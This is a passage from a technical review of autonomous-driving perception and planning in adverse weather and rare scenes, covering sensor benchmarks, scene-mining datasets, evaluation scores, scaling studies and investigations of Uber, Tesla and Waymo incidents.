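All three models improved in dense fog and got worse in all other conditions, so dense-fog scores alone would hide the losses. The lidar detector's score rose by less than a point in dense fog and fell by at least 7 points in the other conditions. Simulated fog had removed so many lidar returns that the detector learned to predict cars in empty regions, which increased its false detections. The fusion network probably learned to rely too little on lidar, even in weather where lidar works well.

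Real weather also combines effects that simulations treat separately. Fog in the recordings often came with snowfall or a dirty windscreen. A defogging program that the team had trained on simulated images raised the camera detector's score by 0.7 points in dense fog but lowered it by 5 points in snow. When the team applied an image-to-image translation method to clear KITTI images, it turned green trees grey and black roads white but did not add realistic fog. *SynFog* (2024) notes that the standard fog equation also doesn't accurately model the lighting of the whole scene or how a real camera forms an image.

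Fog chambers use real droplets and let researchers repeat a scene at a chosen visibility. But chambers limit the distances researchers can test, and their rain can be unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues report that in one Japanese chamber, most lidars recorded the sprinkler water as vertical columns. The chamber in *A Multi-Modal Benchmark* produces rain at 30, 50 and 80 mm an hour, while Zhang and colleagues describe rain above 50 mm an hour as violent and rare even in the tropics.

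Real and artificial weather would be easier to compare if datasets included measurements of the conditions. *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* describes camera and lidar recordings with synchronised measurements of visibility and rainfall. A researcher can estimate α from visibility in metres, but not from a "fog" tag.

### High-resolution radar in Korean snow

The radar in Seeing Through Fog reported at most 100 reflections at a time, which helps explain its low scores. Newer 4D radars measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. K-Radar, with 35,000 frames from South Korea, was the first large dataset to provide full measurements from these radars. Many of its bad-weather recordings come from Gangwon, the province with the most snow. The radar covers only 107° ahead of the car because its data take up so much space, about 12 terabytes compared with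 0.6 for the lidar.

Paek and colleagues found that using height raised their radar detector's AP for cars from 40.1% to 47.4%. They also compared the detector with PointPillars, a lidar detector. Paek and Kong (2025) repeated the comparison in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, but used the same type of network for lidar as for radar. The table shows bird's-eye-view AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.3.

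| Weather | Radar, 2022 | Lidar, 2022 | Radar, 2025 | Lidar, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5 | 56.6 | 41.0 | 76.5 |
| Fog | 76.2 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 86.3 |
| Rain | 58.4 | 57.8 | 32.9 | 77.3 |
| Sleet | 60.3 | 23.1 | 50.6 | 55.3 |
| Heavy snow | 56.6 | 30.8 | 56.3 | 59.5 |

The radar scores changed too, so only scores from the same year are comparable. Lidar was ahead in every row in 2025, whereas radar had been in 2022, so the choice of detector can evidently matter as much as the choice of sensor. Lidar still lost much of its lead in sleet and heavy snow, and at a stricter IoU threshold of 0.5, radar led in heavy snow by 55.1 to 48.1.

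The sensors failed mostly because ice and snow built up on them, rather than because of snow in the air. Sleet froze on the front of the lidar, and after five minutes of driving in heavy snow, a thick layer covered both it and the front camera. Paek and colleagues suggest fitting wipers. A heated or wiped lidar might do much better, so these scores don't measure how well laser light passes through falling snow.

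The high lidar score in fog is also consistent with the earlier results. K-Radar defines fog as weather in which distant objects look dim, a much milder condition than 50 m visibility. Its fog data also comes from only six daytime recordings of about a minute each. At the illustrative correlation of 0.9, the six together are equivalent to about seven independent frames.

Later work has not removed radar's basic limits. According to *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026), detection with a single 4D radar is still worse than with lidar or cameras because the points are sparse and the field of view is narrow. The paper proposes using two radars. Real fog data also remains scarce. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) lists VoD-Fog, a dataset that adds simulated fog to the lidar data and leaves the radar data as recorded. This is a reasonable approximation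 for fog, but it means that tests on the dataset assume radar's advantage from the start.

### Combining the sensors in snow

Paek and Kong also tested a fusion network they had trained on every combination of camera, lidar and radar. It gives more weight to whichever sensors provide useful data in each part of the scene. The results below all come from this one network, so they show more fairly what each sensor adds. The scores are AP for 3D boxes at an IoU of 0.3.

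| Sensors | Cars, normal weather | Cars, heavy snow | Buses and trucks, normal weather | Buses and trucks, heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 40.7 | 56.5 | 22.9 | 51.2 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 37.8 |
| Camera and radar | 49.1 | 57.2 | 24.4 | 56.5 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.7 | 65.4 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| All three | 78.8 | 65.8 | 52.7 | 68.9 |
| All three, lidar damaged | 58.8 | 58.2 | 31.5 | 54.8 |

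For cars, combining lidar and radar beat the better single sensor by 4.7 points in normal weather and by 8.9 in heavy snow. For buses and trucks, the gain in heavy snow was almost 18 points, but in normal weather lidar alone was slightly better than any combination in the table. Combining the sensors helped most when both had lost some information, probably because they had lost different parts of it.

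The camera added little, but Paek and Kong acknowledge that their camera network was weak. They had trained it only in normal and overcast weather. A better network might add more in clear conditions.

### When a covered camera makes detection worse

A camera covered in snow keeps sending images, and a fusion network may go on using them. To measure the effect, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted K-Radar's 58 recordings by how much of the camera's view was blocked. The view was clear in 21, partly blocked in 28, and showed no objects in 9. They then added a camera to two detectors that used lidar and radar. They scored the detectors by AP for cars in bird's-eye view, at an IoU of 0.5.

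| Detector | Clear view | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and reliability map | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with camera and reliability map | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

Adding a camera improved both detectors' results when its view was clear but worsened them when it was blocked. With the camera fully blocked, 3D-LRF scored 13.4 points lower than it did with no camera. The blocked camera reduced accuracy in the same recordings where lidar and radar also did worse.

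To limit the harm, Park and colleagues added a map that estimates the reliability of each part of the image. To train it, they labelled each recording as clear, partly blocked or fully blocked. The network then learned how closely the image features matched those from lidar and radar. This avoided almost all of the harm, and the camera became useful when its view was partly blocked. When the network learned the map from detection errors alone, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. Training seems to require some direct information about which images are bad.

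The K-Radar training used recordings from bad weather, unlike that of Bijelic and colleagues. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many evaluations use the same types of weather for training and testing. Good results on K-Radar are therefore weak evidence of how well a network will perform in types of weather absent from its training data.

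### Removing sensors on purpose

Researchers can test far more failures by altering existing recordings, for example by deleting a camera's images, dropping lidar points or shifting one sensor's data relative to another's. In such tests, many fusion detectors still perform well without one sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector that was trained with random sensor dropout and kept 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without lidar. The detector in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) scored 67.4% mAP with both sensors and 64.5% with lidar alone.

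These figures don't show which detector is more robust. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes that benchmarks differ in how they corrupt the data, how severely they do it and how they score the results. A complete loss of sensor data may also be easier to handle than a partial one, because a network can learn to recognise an empty input, while a snow-covered lens still produces an image.

*MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six camera-lidar detectors on 16 kinds of corruption. A detector's score on clean data did not reliably predict how well it performed on corrupted data. Losing some camera images or some lidar echoes had little effect, but losing both at once had a much larger one. The combined loss is more relevant to winter driving, since snow covered both the lidar and the front camera on the K-Radar car.

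## Datasets selected for rare events

A company that already has millions of kilometres of recordings can find rare events, such as a sofa on the road, without driving farther. It can search the recordings for unusual scenes and publish only those, a practice engineers call scene mining. Deleting or altering sensor data can imitate a broken camera, but it can't put a sofa there.

### Odd objects in older datasets

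*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early example, selected 1,500 images from KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes, and labelled almost 6,000 objects in them. Each object had to be blocking the car's path or about to block it, and had to be either outside the common classes, such as cars and pedestrians, or an unusual example of one.

A million scenes were too many to check by hand, so the team used software to narrow down ONCE:

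1. It removed the laser points on the ground and grouped the rest into clusters, ideally one per object.
2. It projected each cluster into the camera image and drew a box around it.
3. It discarded boxes that mostly covered background, such as buildings and trees.
4. It discarded boxes around objects that an ordinary detector recognised.

This ruled out about 90% of the scenes. People checked the rest and kept 1,057, or roughly 0.1% of the million.

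Lidar is useful for such a search because it can detect objects that no software can identify. On the KITTI images, which the team had chosen without the search software, that software found 44.9% of the large odd objects at an IoU of 0.5, while Faster R-CNN, a standard image detector, found 8.3%. The search software missed about three quarters of the medium-sized objects. A scene needs only one detected object to reach a human checker, so the share of missed scenes should be smaller than the share of missed objects. Even so, ONCE probably contains many odd objects that were not included in CODA.

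Detectors of the time performed poorly on CODA. Li and colleagues measured recall because CODA labels only unusual objects, so a correct box around an ordinary car would count as a false detection. The best recall, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 12.8%. The same detector reached 40.4% on BDD100K, the dataset it was trained on. Even at a threshold of 0.5, no detector found more than about a quarter of the labeled objects in CODA.

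This is partly due to how the team built the test. Detectors learn to treat unlabelled objects as background, so one trained on six classes that don't include traffic cones learns to ignore them. Step 4 also removed objects that a good detector could find. Recall fell by more than 21 points on average even for the common classes, which is better evidence of weakness.

Whether an object counts as odd also depends on the list of classes. Cones and barriers make up most of CODA's objects, yet both are among the ten standard classes in the nuScenes benchmark.

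### Searching 6.4 million miles

Waymo applied scene mining to its own driving logs. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each for testing end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. The segments add up to 22.3 hours, although the paper gives a total of about 12.

The team sorted the scenes into 11 categories, including roadworks, cyclists, debris, special vehicles and vehicles that cut in. Waymo's software had already labelled the logs with the positions, tracks and predicted movements of other road users, so the team could write rules to find, for example, an oncoming vehicle crossing the car's path. For one category, it used Google's Gemini model to look for particular objects. People then reviewed the results. In a case study, the search narrowed the logs as follows:

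| Stage | Miles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving logs | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After the automatic search | 6,888 | 0.1% |
| After human review | About 2,070 | 0.03% |

If the same share applies to driving time, 22.3 hours of randomly chosen driving would include about 24 seconds of such scenes. Collecting 22.3 hours of them without searching for them would take about 74,000 hours of driving.

The 0.03% figure covers all 11 categories together, so a particular event, such as a cyclist losing control, must be far rarer. As a group, though, the scenes are not especially rare. If each lasts 20 seconds at 25 miles per hour, the 2,070 miles contain about 15,000 scenes, or one for every 430 miles driven. A car driven 100 miles a day would encounter one about every four days.

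Waymo released images from eight cameras covering every direction, along with the car's past motion and a simple route command such as "go left". It released no lidar or radar data, even though the search used 3D detections. A camera-only dataset like this can be rich in rare traffic, but researchers can't use it to find out whether a lidar would have detected the broken glass in a debris scene.

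### Why distance from the recorded path misleads

The open-loop tests on nuScenes score a planner by its distance from the recorded path. This kind of scoring works acceptably when there is only one sensible action, but less well in rare events, where there are often several.

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s towards a sofa 40 m ahead, and the recorded driver moves 3 m to the left to pass it. A planner that brakes steadily and stops after 30 m also responds well, but it ends up 30 m from where the recorded car is at that moment. A planner that drives straight into the sofa stays within 3 m of the recorded path.

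Xu and colleagues devised the Rater Feedback Score. Trained raters find the moment when the event first requires a decision. A model generates up to 64 possible paths from that point, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the raters choose three, at least one of which must be good. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults.

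A planner's path is compared with the three rated paths at 3 and 5 seconds. Against a path with mark s, it scores

s · 0.1^max(m − 1, 0).

Here m is the larger of the sideways error and the error along the path, each divided by its tolerance. At 11 m/s and above, the tolerances are 1 m sideways and 4 m along the path at 3 seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m at 5 seconds. At low speeds, they shrink to half these values. The planner's final score is the average of its best of three scores at 3 seconds and its best of three at 5 seconds, with a minimum of 4.

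In the sofa example, suppose the raters gave 10 to changing lanes, 8 to braking and 2 to driving straight on:

| Planned path | Distance from recorded path at 3 s | At 5 s | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes lanes | 0 m | 0 m | 10 |
| Brakes and stops | 11.2 m | 30.1 m | 8 |
| Hits the sofa | 3 m | 3 m | 4 |

The score ranks the paths correctly, but a path that hits the sofa gets the same 4 points as a harmless path that no rater considered. The score also covers only two moments, so a path could clip the sofa between them without losing points. 1.8 m is about the width of a car, so a difference that size can decide whether the car passes a pedestrian or hits one.

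### Results on Waymo's scenes

In the paper, a simple planner based on Gemini scored 7.14 on an internal test set. Training on the new dataset raised the score to 7.22, adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several answers raised it to 7.39. The scores rise in the order one would expect of a sensible measure, but the differences are small.

Among the public entries with detailed reports, scores ranged from 7.54 for a light model with three front cameras to 7.99 for Poutine, which is based on a language model. Poutine's developers used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward in training. AutoVLA, a similar model whose developers used distance as the reward, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the reward, though the two models also had different training data. A model trained to maximise a score should do well on it, so the result is weak evidence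 of better driving.

The paper also suggests that data from other datasets helps planners based on language models, but the entries don't clearly support this. HMVLM, trained only on Waymo's scenes, scored 7.74 and beat AutoVLA, which was also trained on nuPlan and nuScenes.

Across 19 entries, distance error and the new score were only loosely related. WayNet had one of the lowest distance errors, 2.8 m, but scored well below most other entries.

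### Two definitions of a rare scene

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which had recorded KITTI and KITScenes Multimodal, also helped collect a dataset of rare scenes, KITScenes LongTail. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. It contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios, or two and a half hours in total, gathered over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. Each scenario has video from six cameras that together cover every direction.

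The team looked for accidents, road closures, roadworks and bad weather. It also treated conditions as rare if they fell outside the most common 80% of scenes in nuScenes. Night driving counted because about 88% of nuScenes scenes are in daylight, and overtaking at more than 100 km/h counted because the nuScenes cars never exceeded about 60 km/h. The team kept some ordinary junctions to test whether models follow instructions.

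Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, judged how rare an event was by its effect on the ego vehicle. Engineers at the self-driving company Motional had already filtered its driving logs, which the researchers cut into more than 100,000 clips. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, scored each clip from 1 to 10 based on its front-camera video. A score of 5 required something unusual that made the car brake, yield, change lanes or otherwise alter its behaviour. Human experts then checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them.

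The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from several American cities, including Las Vegas and Boston. It includes camera images, lidar, maps and object labels. More than 80% of the clips scored 5 to 6, the lowest accepted band, which doesn't require an imminent conflict. Only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10.

Applied to the same hypothetical recordings, the two definitions would keep different scenes:

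| Scene | KITScenes LongTail | nuReasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks force the car to change lanes | Kept | Kept |
| Uneventful drive through a town at night | Kept | Dropped |
| Routine overtaking at 120 km/h | Kept | Dropped |
| Car brakes for a badly parked van on a sunny day | Only if someone picks it out | Kept |
| Car passes a deer at the roadside without slowing | Only if someone picks it out | Dropped |

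The first definition fills gaps in nuScenes, but many of the scenes it selects are common on real roads. The second is closer to what makes driving difficult, but it depends on the recorded car having reacted. If a child stepped off the kerb and the car carried on because nobody noticed, the clip could be dropped, although it would be among the most valuable in the archive. The rule also removes cases in which carrying on was right, such as when a plastic bag blows across the road. A planner trained only on the remaining clips might learn to respond to anything unusual.

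### Models that state one action and take another

Wagner and colleagues used their scenes to test ten models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. Each model gave a steering action and an acceleration action for the first three seconds and for the last two. A small classifier identified these actions in the text, and the team compared them with the planned path.

Depending on the model, at least one of the four stated actions disagreed with the path in 50% to 97% of the scenarios. This test is strict because a single mismatch counts against the whole scenario. On average, the path matched 50% to 77% of individual actions. Some disagreements may also be slight, since at high speed a sideways shift of only 0.2 m separates "steer straight" from "steer slightly".

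Converting the stated actions into a path with a simple model of how a car moves improved planning for eight of the ten models. The exceptions were NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the two best planners in the test, whose own paths were better than their stated actions.

The written reasoning seems to have little influence on the path. Preventing Alpamayo 2 from using it changed the planning score from 5.06 to 5.10 out of 10. Huang and colleagues found something similar with their own planner. Training it to predict written explanations of driving decisions along with the path raised its score from 64.98 to 70.91 out of 100. A version that also wrote out its reasoning while driving scored 70.23 and took more than eight times as long. Explanations can evidently help a model learn, even if writing them while driving doesn't improve its score.

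Wagner and colleagues also avoided scoring plans by distance alone. Their score compares a plan with several labelled paths, including some that crash or ignore the instruction. In simulated scenes, it had a correlation of 0.59 with a closed-loop driving score, compared with −0.45 for distance error. This correlation is stronger but still leaves most of the variation in the driving score unexplained.

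### What a search leaves behind

A search can find only events that its rules, sensors and models can detect. The nuReasoning model used images from the front camera, so it could easily miss a motorcycle coming up fast from behind. Waymo's rules depended on its detection software, and an object that the software missed would not trigger them, so the worst perception failures may be the hardest to find.

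Human review removes false finds but doesn't recover missed scenes. Huang and colleagues report how many of the selected clips their experts confirmed, but not how many good clips the model rejected. Checking a random sample of the rejected material would give an estimate, but the sample has to be large. If reviewers watched 1,000 random miles that Waymo's search had rejected and found nothing, missed scenes could still make up to 0.3% of the rejected miles by the rule of three, which is ten times the share Waymo kept. Showing that the search had found at least three quarters of the rare driving would take about 30,000 miles with no missed scenes, or less than half a percent of the archive.

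As in nuScenes, selection also changes how often events appear, and Huang and colleagues warn of this in nuReasoning. A failure rate measured on such scenes is therefore not a failure rate on the road. Suppose a planner fails once in every 10 miles of rare scenes and once in every million miles of ordinary driving. If rare scenes make up 0.03% of all miles, its overall rate is

0.0003 × 1/10 + 0.9997 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.000031 per mile,

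or about one failure in 32,000 miles. The selected scenes alone would suggest one in 10.

A developer who knows how common each kind of scene is can correct the problem by weighting the results accordingly. Waymo could do this with its own archive, but Xu and colleagues give only the overall share, not the share for each category. For nuReasoning, even the overall share is unknown because Motional had filtered the logs beforehand. Weighting also can't account for scenes that the search missed.

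Other uses depend less on knowing how often scenes occur in real driving. Researchers can compare two planners on the same difficult scenes without this information, and a training set does not need to contain scenes in the same proportions as real driving.

### How error falls with more driving

The alternative to selecting scenes is to train on more driving. Naumann, Gu and colleagues tested this at NVIDIA in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), using datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours from more than ten countries. Their planner used three cameras facing forward, left and right. They kept the training and test areas separate.

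Studies of this kind usually fit a power law, in which the error after x hours of training data is

E = βx^(−c).

With an illustrative c of 0.1, doubling the data lowers the error by about 7%, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. Lowering the error by 5% takes 1.67 times as much data, which is another 670 hours for a 1,000-hour dataset and another 67,000 for a 100,000-hour one. Larger models can make better use of the extra driving data. In the NVIDIA study, a larger image network improved faster than a smaller one once there was plenty of data, for lane keeping, lane changes and turns.

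*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers at Waymo. Its model predicts how the car and other road users will move. The model receives their positions, the road layout and the traffic lights, but no camera images. As training compute increased, the model's error fell as a power law and its driving in closed-loop simulation improved.

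For the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model would be, leaving more of the budget for data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models may need more examples to learn less common kinds of driving. Developers could collect more data or choose it more carefully.

The benefit of more data also depends on the type of planner. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that, in the CARLA driving simulator, planners that output a single path improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. Diffusion planners, which can generate several different paths, started out worse but kept improving steadily up to the largest dataset. One possible reason is that when good drivers choose different paths, a single-path planner may average them.

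### Rare scenes or more ordinary driving

In theory, targeting rare scenes should reduce the error on them with far less data than enlarging the whole dataset. Suppose the error on each kind of scene follows its own power law, and training on one kind doesn't help with another. If rare scenes make up 0.03% of a dataset, a developer can double the number of rare scenes by doubling the whole dataset or by adding just 0.03% more data, all of it rare scenes. Both would reduce the error on rare scenes equally. But the targeted data would hardly change the average error over all driving, so a developer who looked only at the average might conclude that the added data was useless.

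The most direct evidence for selecting rare events is still a 2024 study of imitation learning that found large gains from adding a little long-tail data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that adding rare scenarios in that study worked better than adding randomly chosen ones. The larger studies don't settle whether rare scenarios help more. Naumann and colleagues deliberately kept the mix of conditions constant as their datasets grew, and they did not examine which parts of the data improved the planner most. Almost 92% of their data is lane keeping and 3% is lane changes.

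The nuReasoning experiments give limited evidence on whether training on many roadwork scenes improves planning. Roadworks make up 42.8% of the training clips. When Huang and colleagues removed enough of them to lower the share to 20%, the planning score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. This also removed about 28% of the training data, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having fewer roadwork scenes from the effect of having less data.

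The nuReasoning paper also tested planners across datasets. On nuReasoning, a planner trained on NAVSIM, a benchmark of more ordinary driving, scored 52.63, compared with 64.98 for one trained on nuReasoning without written explanations. On NAVSIM, the best planner trained on nuReasoning scored 72.73, compared with 81.95 for the NAVSIM-trained planner. Training on rare scenes therefore did not replace training on ordinary ones, though the two datasets also have different sensors, which may account for part of both gaps.

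A fair test would train two planners on the same starting dataset, adding rare driving for one and the same number of hours of ordinary driving for the other, then score both on rare and ordinary scenes. None of these 2025 and 2026 studies reports that comparison for real driving.

### Building rare scenes in a simulator

Developers can also simulate rare scenes that nobody has recorded. The CARLA study's software could generate more than a million combinations of route and scenario, though the team added only 8,000 of them to its training data. Such simulators usually control other road users with fixed rules, which limits how unexpectedly those road users can behave.

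Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, used language models instead of rules to control simulated people and vehicles. Their benchmark, SemanticPlan, has more than 230 scenarios, which add these people and vehicles to real scenes from nuPlan. Each added person or vehicle has written instructions, such as running across the road to catch a bus. Every two seconds, a model receives a description of the surroundings and chooses an action, which the simulator turns into physically plausible movement.

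PDM Hybrid scored highest of the eight planners in the collision tests, with 0.651 out of 1. Diffusion Planner made the most progress along its route (0.935) but had a safety score of only 0.425. However, the added people did not respond to the planner's car, because the team saved computing time by generating their movements in advance and replaying them for every planner. A pedestrian who would have stepped back from an approaching car might walk into it.

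In the ten types of scenario that the team could check automatically, the simulated people did what the scenario intended 88.9% of the time. They moved at 2.04 m/s on average, about twice as fast as the people in the nuPlan recordings. Some of them were supposed to be running, but the extra speed could make the scenes harder than real ones.

Simulators also cannot represent every rare scenario. Annotators listed about 80 types of rare scenario from their own driving experience. The team then dropped those that depended mainly on appearance, including snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, which left just over 50. Planners in nuPlan receive the positions of objects rather than camera images, so they do not have to recognise hazards such as potholes. In Waymo's collection of real scenes, by contrast, debris and other road hazards are one of the three largest categories.

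## Deployed vehicles and the limits of their sensing and data

Vehicles on public roads meet potholes and debris that simulators leave out, but investigators can seldom tell from the vehicles' failures what the training data lacked, because the companies that run them train them on private recordings. Investigators can often establish what the sensors registered and what the software did next, but not how many similar scenes the software had learned from.

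A company's answers to a regulator may not be made public. In summer 2025, Tesla replied to questions from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about crashes in poor visibility and requested confidentiality for the entire response. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), no public version exists.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

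On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and had street lighting, and an operator sat behind the wheel.

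The sensors detected the woman in time for the car to stop. Fortune (2019), citing the NTSB's findings, reported that the radar first registered her about 5.6 seconds before impact. Just Auto gives the car's speed at about that moment as 43 mph (19 m/s), so she was roughly 108 m away. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 46 m to stop from that speed.

The software did not use the warning. It first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. She was then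 about 23 m away, and even with full braking from that moment, the car would have hit her at about 15 mph.

The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It also found causes outside the software, which TTNews lists as the operator's inattention, Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators, and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while probably impaired by drugs. Uber had disabled emergency braking in the car. Tempe police determined that the operator had been watching a television programme.

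The findings quoted here don't establish that Uber's training data contained too few jaywalkers. More examples of people pushing bicycles at night might have made the classification more stable, but they would not by themselves have changed the system's design, which did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Gaps in the data and the design may both have contributed to the crash.

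Uber also had some warning from its own driving. Its 40 test cars in Tempe had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor rear-end collisions, which would have been little help in training the software to handle pedestrians, but one car hit a bollard in a bicycle lane.

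### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In Tempe, the software failed even though the sensors worked. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns crashes in which the sensors may have detected too little. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone.

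NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 because of four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it either closes an investigation or pursues a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and it planned to analyse six more incidents. NHTSA estimates that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

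The alleged defect is a failure to warn. When Tesla dropped radar, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was impaired and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, this software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

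The fatal crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. The victim was a 71-year-old woman who had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入*, 2026). Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA in June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started work on an update to its warning software the next day. It settled a lawsuit by the woman's family in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

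Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though "affected" need not mean "prevented". The update would probably not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said that a newer technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare.

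NHTSA then asked Tesla unusually direct questions about training data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July. The letter covers two versions of the warning software, which Tesla calls the "Vision Failsafe". For each, NHTSA requested the size of the training, validation and test sets and the number of examples showing fog, glare or airborne dust. It also requested counts of correct alerts, false alerts and misses.

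A warning system for a rare condition can easily produce mostly false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously bad in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the software detects 95% of those minutes but also triggers in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes it would give 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts would be justified. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the alerts. Raising the detection threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more real cases.

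Tesla may have faced this trade-off. In 2024 it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain why, and to describe every change meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility. Tesla's reasons are not public, but too many false alarms would be a plausible explanation.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks for material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has not established that radar would have prevented the crashes. Fog and dust affect radar much less than cameras, and radar would probably have detected a vehicle ahead. A person standing on the road reflects a much weaker signal than a vehicle does, and the software would still have had to act on any detection.

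Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one on "Radar Saves Us", but not for those about training data. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars have cameras, lidar and radar, and they drive without anyone at the wheel. Their recent recalls mostly concern unusual scenes that the cars handled badly. In these recalls, Waymo files a report with NHTSA and updates the software, usually without taking a car off the road.

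| Filed | Failure | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus still had its stop signals active | Software update, completed in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Interim: tighter weather limits and new maps |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software update, completed in June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | None yet, so the cars stay off freeways |
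| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, reportedly already deployed |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall of cars that could slow without stopping after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. Detection had therefore worked, at least in the cases described. The interim fix listed by NHTSA narrowed the operational design domain to keep cars away from floods, but did not make them able to handle floods.

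### School buses after the fix

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its flashing red lights and extended stop arm signal that children are getting on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why its cars sometimes did not stay stopped. The cars had long been programmed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

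Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and by 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The company said the sensors used to detect and avoid people had remained fully functional.

If Waymo's own account is right, the failure came from two pieces of software that had each seemed reasonable until one of them changed. This may suggest a gap in testing, because replaying enough recorded stops with the new software might have revealed the problem before release. It doesn't suggest that Waymo had too few recordings of school buses. Waymo has not described its tests in the filing.

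A later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

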